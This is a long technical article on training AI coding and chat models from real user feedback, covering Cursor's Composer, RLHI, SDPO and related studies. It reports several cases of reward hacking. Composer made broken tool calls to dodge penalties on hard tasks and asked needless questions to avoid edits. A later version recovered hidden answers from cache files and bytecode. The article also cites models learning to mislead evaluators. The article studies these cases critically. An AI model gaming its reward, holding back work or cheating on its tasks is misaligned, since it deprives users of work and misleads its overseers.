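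There was also a penalty for effort, so that Composer would answer easy requests quickly. If $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, the penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the 7 after that cost another 2. Extra effort is therefore expensive on a task that needs a few steps and cheap on one that needs hundreds.

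On CursorBench, Cursor's internal test of tasks from its own engineers, Kimi K2.5 solved 36.0% and Composer 2 solved 61.3%. RL raised both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts, so the model was finding new solutions as well as choosing more reliably among those it could already find. Cursor credits the improvement to continued pretraining and simulated RL, neither of which uses feedback from live users.

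### Why Cursor also trains on users

Simulation works well for code because a computer is easy to copy. Cursor can give the model a virtual machine with the right files and software, where a command will have much the same result as on a programmer's own machine. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much harder to simulate the programmer. A simulated user is itself a model, so its errors introduce errors into the training.

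CursorBench's task descriptions suggest how much programmers leave unsaid. Their median length is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, although CursorBench tasks require far more code. Someone who writes a one-line request for a fix may have firm views about which files the agent may touch or how much it should explain. The person's reaction to the agent's work might reveal these views, which a test suite can't detect.

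A model trained in simulation may also learn habits that only work there. Cassano says models can sometimes tell that an environment is artificial and behave differently in it, trying tricks to get a better reward. Training on live use avoids this problem because the environment is real.

But Cassano also explained why live training, which Cursor calls real-time RL, can only improve a model that is already good, and Dzhulgakov called it the cherry on top. Nobody would use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Mistakes in production also reach a customer, instead of only wasting computing time as they do in simulation. And in simulation, Composer can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If it succeeds in 3 attempts out of 16, the developer knows the task is hard and can reward those three accordingly. With a real user, it gets only one attempt, and a failure could mean that the model did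 badly or that the task was nearly impossible.

### A checkpoint every five hours

Each round begins with the current checkpoint answering requests. Software in the editor records what users do with the responses and sends the data to Cursor, which collects billions of tokens of interactions per round.

A data pipeline then turns the records into rewards. Cassano declined to discuss the details of Composer's reward, but said that in live training Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a response. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses in live experiments. Keep Rate is the share of the agent's code changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably got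 what they wanted, while one who pastes in an error report probably didn't. Cursor hasn't said whether it also uses these measures as rewards.

In the third step, Cursor calculates an update from the rewards and applies it to all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint on tests, including CursorBench, to check whether the model has unexpectedly become worse. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model, and the next round begins.

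A round takes about five hours. A model the size of Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, so moving all the weights could easily be a bottleneck. But RL changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Cursor and Fireworks send just the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes. Sequoia Capital's interview confirms that live training uses the same system.

### Noisy rewards and large batches

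A user's reaction is a poor measure of any single response. A programmer may delete good code because the plan has changed, or keep bad code because they haven't run it yet. Averaging over many responses reduces this noise, but slowly. Suppose users keep 50% of the edits that Composer makes in one style and 51% of those in a slightly better style. With 1,000 edits in each style, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the difference. It takes about 80,000 edits in each style to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point. Composer's responses vary in many ways at once, so a round has to contain enough data to distinguish several small effects.

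The data must also come from the model's current checkpoint. Suppose that checkpoint asks too few questions, and users respond well when it asks one. An update based on their reactions makes questions more common. Reusing the same data for the next update will make them more common again, although the new checkpoint may already be asking enough. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

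During live training, the GPUs that update the weights sit idle much of the time until users react. Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient" for this reason. In simulation, Composer 2 generates new attempts while training continues on slightly older ones, which keeps the GPUs busy.

### The live test of Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test in which live training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures.

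| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, and users had previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep 81.8%. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, the rate would have fallen to 9.7%. With Cursor's traffic, even such small differences could be statistically reliable, but the post gives no sample size or confidence interval. It also doesn't describe the control version or give the test's length. The result reflects all the changes between the two versions, so some of the drop in dissatisfied messages might come from shorter waits.

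The share of edits that users keep is also a flawed measure because it leaves out requests where the agent makes no edit. Suppose 70 of every 100 requests are routine and users keep 90% of the resulting edits, while the other 30 are risky and users keep 40%. If the agent attempts everything, users keep 75 edits, a rate of 75%. If it instead asks a question about each risky request and never makes the edit, users keep only 63 edits, but the rate rises to 90%. The agent also responds faster. A user who patiently answers the question may not count as dissatisfied, so all three measures could improve while the agent does less work. There is no evidence that this happened in the test of Composer 1.5, but Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

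### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. A call fails if its format is invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

Suppose an agent receives 50 easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 hard tasks, where it succeeds 20% of the time. Each success earns +1 and each failure earns −1. The table compares an agent that attempts every task with one that makes a broken call on every hard task.

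| | Attempts every task | Breaks off on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 55 | 45 |
| Average reward, broken calls discarded | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward, broken calls scored −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

When Cursor discards the broken calls, the agent that completes fewer tasks has a much higher average reward. As in the earlier example of malformed commands, a discarded call carries no penalty, while a valid attempt at a hard task earns −0.6 on average.

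Cursor fixed the reward by including broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a broken call on a hard task now earns −1, so an attempt scores 0.4 points higher. Cursor's records already included users' bad experiences with broken calls, but the company had been leaving them out of training.

### Too many questions

The other hack was harder to recognise because Cursor does want Composer to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant "the incentive never reverses". Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

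They don't say what the quirk was, but a simple reward can produce the same effect. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user keeps the edit, an edit earns $2p - 1$ on average, so asking earns more whenever $p$ is below 50%. Take an ambiguous request with a $p$ of 30%. If the user's answer raises $p$ to 90%, the question was useful, and Composer should then make the edit. For a request that is clear but difficult, with a $p$ of 40%, an edit earns −0.2 on average, so asking again earns more than editing. But the answer adds no information, so $p$ stays at 40% and another question is still the better choice.

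This is the same structure as Tab's reward, in which showing nothing earns 0. It works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas one who has asked Composer for an edit and gets nothing is still waiting for it.

Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and modified the reward until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published the modification. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 for each question would be enough. An edit is then better than a question whenever $p$ is above 35%, so Composer would attempt the difficult request, where $p$ is 40%, and still ask about the ambiguous one, where $p$ is 30%. If the penalty were too high, Composer would start guessing what ambiguous requests mean. Quick detection matters here too, because effects compound across rounds and a five-hour cycle allows more than 30 rounds in a week.

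### Whether users catch the hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data or turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model "by definition", and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

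That argument depends mostly on its condition that the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture this, so the condition assumes the problem away. Cursor's two examples also don't fit the claim well. Users' reactions couldn't correct the broken calls while the pipeline was discarding those cases. Engineers noticed the excess of questions because they were tracking the edit rate, which they could also have done in simulation.

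Cursor has since caught hacks in simulation by similar means. For Composer 2.5, it removed features from working codebases and trained the model to rebuild them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover Python cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. Another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor found both cases using AI agents as monitoring tools. Cheating in simulation can therefore be detected, but not by looking at the score alone.

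Other evidence from Cursor gives the claim some support. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that measurements on live traffic catch regressions that the company's offline tests miss, such as output that passes an automatic grader but feels worse to a developer. Programmers also have a stronger incentive than paid raters to notice mistakes, because they have to use the code. If an agent deletes the wrong file or leaves a program unable to start, they will quickly give negative feedback.

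Users are much less likely to catch problems that don't show up immediately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined programs from a model trained on human approval. Some of the model's incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that each evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and were more complex, which made their errors harder to find than errors in the original model's programs. The evaluators were study participants, not programmers working on their own projects, but they were deliberately checking the code, which many users don't do.

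Real projects also accumulate problems of this kind. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted. The analysis suggests that the accumulated problems then slowed the projects down. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before the first Composer model, so the study can't show how live training affected code quality. But programmers in the study kept a good deal of code that made later work harder, and a reward for kept edits would reinforce such code too.

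Survival in a codebase is an ambiguous measure of quality even over long periods, since code may remain because it is good or because nobody has touched that part of the project since. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that comparisons between the survival of agents' code and humans' code depend on how researchers measure it. Programmers modified code written with Copilot at about 65% of the rate for human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the apparent differences disappeared under more careful statistical analysis, though the data within individual projects were so sparse that only a very large difference could have been detected.

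User feedback also depends on who gives it. In a study of tens of thousands of its users, Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Whether someone accepts an agent's edits depends partly on how well the code matches their intentions and partly on their threshold for applying generated code. Random assignment balances these differences between the two arms of an A/B test but doesn't remove them from the reward.

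The claim therefore holds only for failures that users notice quickly and that affect the reward. A developer needs separate measures for faults that take months to matter and for cases lost between the editor and the training data. These could include the edit rate, which revealed the excessive questions, or an audit of what the pipeline discards.

### Composer 2.5 and the move to Grok

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, used the same Kimi K2.5 base as Composer 2 and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor also trained it with a new method for correcting local mistakes. When an attempt contains hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist has almost no effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore inserted a hint at that point in the record, such as a list of the available tools, and calculated how the hint changed the model's token probabilities. It then trained the model,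 without the hint, towards those new probabilities for that turn only, and used the ordinary reward for the rest of the attempt.

Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, and Cursor previewed a large new model called Composer 3, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*. The large model that the two companies released in July was called Grok 4.5. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that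 Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the agent software that had made it popular.

The Grok models learn from Cursor's users differently. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of how developers work with agents. But the RL it describes took place in constructed environments, with problems too hard for leading models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither mentions real-time RL. Cursor may still be using real-time RL, particularly for Composer 2.5, which remained available after Grok 4.5 appeared, but it has published no results from live training since those for Composer 1.5.

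Grok 4.5 also exposed a weakness in Cursor's pre-release check. An earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. A company that trains on its users' work and tests on its engineers' work has to keep the two separate, because its engineers are also users.

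Longer tasks make the five-hour cycle difficult to maintain. When Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026, most interactions were short, and Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to start working in the background for hours at a time. Feedback would then arrive less often but be clearer, because the user would be judging finished work instead of one edit. But a six-hour task outlasts a five-hour round, so the data couldn't be fully on-policy. Cassano said Cursor was shortening the cycle to make training stable but would eventually have to lengthen it again. Longer tasks also make it harder to work out which of several hundred steps a user liked or disliked.

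Users may also see less of what each agent does. Grok Build's new window can run dozens or hundreds of agents in parallel, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the growing bottleneck in software development. A programmer who supervises that many agents can't read every change, so an edit may stay in the codebase without anyone having examined it.

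## Learning from what users write next

A user who replies "I said YES or NO only" gives no rating, but the reply shows what was wrong with the answer, while a thumbs down would show only that it failed. Cursor already has a language model read such replies in its live tests. Researchers without their own product have used public logs of real users talking to older models. They can train on those users' reactions, but they can't release the new model to the same people and see what they write next.

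### What the logs contain

Two public collections supply most of the data. WildChat holds over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, where people go mainly to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday use, and LMSYS-Chat-1M as having shorter conversations and more ill-defined tasks. A third dataset, WildFeedback, consists of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected because they contain complaints, corrections or requests for revision.

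Most follow-up messages contain no clear feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Of the messages after the opening request, 55% made a new request, 36% retried the previous one with some feedback, 7% repeated it without adding anything, and fewer than 2% expressed satisfaction. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a different model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from the same logs and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

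The two counts differ partly because the researchers disagree about what feedback is. In one conversation, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes see it. Jin and colleagues treat the second question as a sign that the first answer lacked something. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement", so their scheme would probably raise the first answer's score. The user may just have thought of another question. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states that such methods must assume that users who give feedback are, on average, steering the model towards a response they will like better. This assumption need not hold in every conversation, since a follow-up may move the task forward and users may change their goals.

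Language models also miss a lot of feedback. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user turn in about 110 conversations and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

Praise is rare, and training on it can reinforce bad behavior. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found users praising models for complying with improper requests, sometimes to coax them into doing more. The researchers therefore trained mainly on complaints.

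### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first condenses a user's past messages into a persona, a list of up to five preferences such as "include statistics". Two training methods then use the persona.

The first method, user-guided rewrites, requires a complaint from the user. For example, if a user asks for a 2,000-word essay and then objects that it is too short, the model rewrites the essay to address the objection. The rewrite becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair and the original becomes the rejected one, with the persona included in the prompt.

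The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that users didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them, taking the user's persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. Users never saw these answers, so they contribute only their requests and histories.

Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's text, so they replaced the assistant's side of each conversation with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training. This brings the rejected answers closer to on-policy data, but the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, so a complaint that an essay was too short may now follow a Llama essay that was long enough.

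The table compares each method with a control that leaves out the information from users. In the first column, OpenAI's o3 model, acting as the user, compared each answer with ChatGPT's original. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Training | Preferred by simulated user | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
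| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Training on rewrites guided by users' complaints raised the model's score with the simulated user by 19.5 points, while training on rewrites that ignored the complaints raised it by 13.8. The complaints therefore added 5.7 points there, but only half a point on AlpacaEval. They helped the model suit those users but barely changed the general quality of its answers. In a small human study, ten participants preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama about 73% and 74% of the time, though they were judging other people's conversations.

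Without filtering, guided rewrites kept only about a tenth of their gain with the simulated user. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. They also dropped pairs in which the rejected answer was short or scored very badly, or in which the two scores were far apart, because these patterns often point to an unclear prompt. This removes harmful and confused demands, but a complaint affects training only if the reward model, which has no information about the user, scores the rewrite higher. The filters therefore also remove valid corrections that the reward model wrongly scores lower.

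Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten. Jin and colleagues report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8% in an experiment with simulated users, who pointed out the first faulty step in a maths solution. Human annotators had already located those errors, so the simulated complaints were more reliable than most real ones would be.

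### Scoring each token in hindsight

RLHI has to generate a second answer to compare with the first. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by asking how likely each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known the user's next message. They call the method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), since the model with this hint acts as the teacher of the same model without it. Each token's score is

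$$\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{context, follow-up}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}),$$

where the context is the conversation so far and the part of the answer that comes before the token. To calculate the first term, Buening and colleagues add the follow-up to the prompt, label it as a future user message, and instruct the model to use it as a guide. The model writes nothing new. It only recalculates the probabilities of tokens that are already there.

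In their example, a user asks the model to answer with YES or NO whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With illustrative probabilities, the scores might be:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
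| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

The scores then replace the advantage in the policy gradient. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely. If stopping was the main alternative to the comma, stopping gains most of the probability the comma loses. The later words get small penalties because, once the comma is there, some explanation will follow with or without the hint. A thumbs down for the whole answer would also have made "YES" less likely, even though the user wanted that part.

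The method also needs no separate filter for many irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the hint hardly changed the probabilities of the email's tokens, so the scores were close to zero.

Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that, under idealised assumptions, the score of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model with the hint behaves like a Bayesian, raising the probability of answers that would explain the follow-up:

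$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{conversation, follow-up}) \;\propto\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{conversation}) \times p(\text{follow-up} \mid \text{conversation, answer}).$$

This Bayesian argument fits the paper's own example badly. "I said YES or NO only" is a likely reaction to "YES, water is wet" and a very unlikely one to "YES", so under Bayes' rule the complaint should make the long answer *more* probable. SDPO makes it less probable because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance rather than as evidence about what the model wrote. The normalising term also depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel the way $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The argument gives some intuition, but the evidence for SDPO has to come from the experiments.

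### Results on real conversations

Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 follow-ups. They repeated the experiment for one model with 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge and reasoning.

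| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard (maths and code) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| SDPO on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| SDPO on random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| SDPO on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| SFT on the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

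The gains for Qwen3-8B are small. Its 1.1-point gain on IFEval amounts to about six more correct answers out of 541 prompts, and the main results have no error margins. But AlpacaEval and IFEval scores rose for all four models, which would be surprising if the method had no effect. Training on random conversations gave about half the gain on those two benchmarks and lowered scores on the hard maths and coding prompts by 0.6 points. Unfiltered data hurts SDPO less than it hurts RLHI's rewrites, though SDPO still benefits from selection.

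Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points out of 9.0 on the hard prompts. Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Because the model is its own teacher, any misreading of a complaint directly affects how its weights are updated.

These experiments may understate what SDPO could do in a live loop, where the deployed model would score its own answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers, so the data were off-policy, and the logs lack the token probabilities needed to correct for that.

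The last row of the table, where SFT halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, is a weak test of SFT in general. Buening and colleagues ran it to check that SDPO's gains didn't come simply from imitating the answers in the logs. Some of those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these benchmarks, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Imitating answers that people complained about should make a good model worse. A fairer test would fine-tune on corrected answers. Jin and colleagues did this with their rewrites, and SFT still did worse than DPO, though by less than one would expect from this table.

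### Adapting to simulated users

SDPO can also adapt a model to one user. Buening and colleagues gave a simulated user a preference for concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on that user's replies. The trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and it won more than 95% after 200. When they reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model soon changed its style to match. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

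Real users would be much harder to learn from than the simulated user, which was a language model told to comment only on whether the answer matched its profile. Practically every follow-up was therefore relevant feedback. The same language model then judged the results and was told to ignore factual correctness. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real feedback, counting it as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97.0% of tasks and real users on 50.4%, even though the real conversations came from a set that Peng and colleagues had already filtered for feedback.

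### A reward model built from follow-ups

Rewrites and token scores apply only to conversations that have already happened. A reward model can score new answers, and Peng and colleagues trained one, WildReward, on 186,000 answers from WildChat. They labelled each answer from 1 to 4 according to whether the user rejected it, corrected it, engaged with it or was clearly satisfied, and left out the neutral cases. The model estimates the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each level, and its score is

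$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. As with Meta's heart predictor, training needs no pairs of answers.

Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues used another language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. In a safety test of the 4-billion-parameter version, this small change raised the share of cases in which it correctly preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They say less about the other half of the test, where the request is harmless and the helpful answer should win, and where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction was worth making, but it introduced some bias towards refusals.

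The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch a preference for style over correctness, higher than all eight conventional reward models in the comparison, the best of which scored 62.8%. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, an older general test, where most of the conventional models did better and the best score was 95.1%.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. When the model generated new answers throughout training, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model. When they sampled all the answers in advance, the average reached only 58.6. This suggests that on-policy answers mattered at least as much as the source of the reward, although the online training also used eight answers per prompt instead of four.

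### When the complaint makes training worse

Liu and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They took WildChat and LMSYS conversations in which a user had complained. They then had GPT-4o-mini produce a better answer, either by answering the original request afresh or by revising the old answer using the complaint. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on about 20,000 of the new answers. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions that people wrote as a test, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

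| Fine-tuning data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revisions using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions and by far the worst on the complex questions. With LMSYS data, it improved only Vicuna's results on MT-Bench and again worsened both models' results on WildBench.

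A likely cause is that the revised answers contain details that were missing from the original request. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Fine-tuning pairs the revised, vegan recipe with the original request, which teaches the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks about pasta. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench requests tend to specify exactly what the user wants, and that a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

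Poor selection may have added to the damage. If GPT-4o-mini picked out complaints for training as inaccurately as it did in the hand-labelled conversations, about two in five of the messages it selected were not feedback, and the revisions based on them addressed complaints users had not made.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. They then asked a stronger Gemini model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the issue. It chose that revision in just 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Further tests with deliberately corrupted answers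 suggest this happens because models are worse at recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves, and give too much credit for changes of style.

This would make feedback look less useful than it is, especially on hard questions, and GPT-4 judged both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks. But this effect probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 51.7 to 31.8. The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. Another language model decided whether each issue was resolved by checking whether the revision addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written using that feedback. Its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only the revisions and didn't train a model on them.

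### What would reconcile the results

The studies conflict less given what each one compared. A model can improve after training on users' conversations without learning much from their follow-up messages. In RLHI, rewrites that ignored the complaint produced most of the gain, and on general benchmarks they did almost as well as rewrites guided by it. Liu and colleagues also found that fresh answers from a stronger model helped a great deal, and their negative result concerns only the added benefit of using the complaint. SDPO has no equivalent control, such as the same training with follow-ups shuffled between conversations, so it is hard to say how much of its smaller gain came from the content of the messages.

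It also matters whether a complaint applies to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify real feedback, and it labelled 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question. The vegan request does not apply to everyone. RLHI puts a persona in the prompt, so training can link the vegan recipe to a user who avoids animal products. Liu and colleagues gave their models no such information, so the models could only learn the preference as a general habit. SDPO has the same risk because it also trains the model to act on a message it won't have seen when it answers.

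Li and colleagues tested this explanation. They split each follow-up into corrections that any valid answer must satisfy, optional preferences, and content with nothing to learn from. In Qwen3-8B's training data from real conversations, the shares were 19%, 43% and 38%. They then trained two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on top of a frozen model. The first is trained only on the necessary corrections, using a form of SDPO. The second is used to check whether an optional preference applies to the finished answer. When they trained the first adapter on both kinds of feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell from 66.4 to 64.6 and its IFEval score from 69.7 to 67.6. These drops are modest but consistent with the explanation.

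They also retested ordinary SDPO, using simulated feedback on each model's own answers. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered the larger model's from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method reached 55.9 and 53.2. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but these results are still a reason for caution about SDPO's gains.

None of these studies ran a decisive experiment, which would train the same model twice on the same logs, once with the content of the complaints and once without it, and keep general corrections separate from personal preferences. The original users, or at least a judge who had been told what was wrong with the first answers, would then judge the new ones.

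### Polite thanks for failed work

A training loop would also repeat any misreading of users' reactions in every round. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested such a loop in 127 simulated runs, some covering a year. Very small Qwen3 models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set of runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes, but clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the models were doing no better than ones that judged their own work.

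In 97 two-week runs on a simulated shopping site, performance at the end tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). The worst case was a customer-service test in which the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting follow-up messages more accurately would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that the agent had failed.

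## Agents that keep learning from one user

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor train one model on the reactions of many people. A personal agent, which reads its owner's files, runs commands and writes documents, could instead learn from its owner alone. The developer would then know whose preferences the agent was learning. But one user gives only a few reactions a day, so each misread reaction would affect training more. The main studies of such agents used simulated users.

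### Training while the user works

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains the model behind it during ordinary use. The agent software runs on the user's computer and sends each request to a server that hosts the model. A new request also includes the reaction to the previous response, which may be the user's reply or the output of a tool the agent called. The server trains only on the main exchange, not on side tasks such as tidying the agent's memory.

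Serving, judging and training run as separate processes, so none has to wait for the others. The trainer starts an update whenever 16 new examples have arrived, and the server then switches to the new weights. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system used four GPUs for training, two for answering requests and two for judging.

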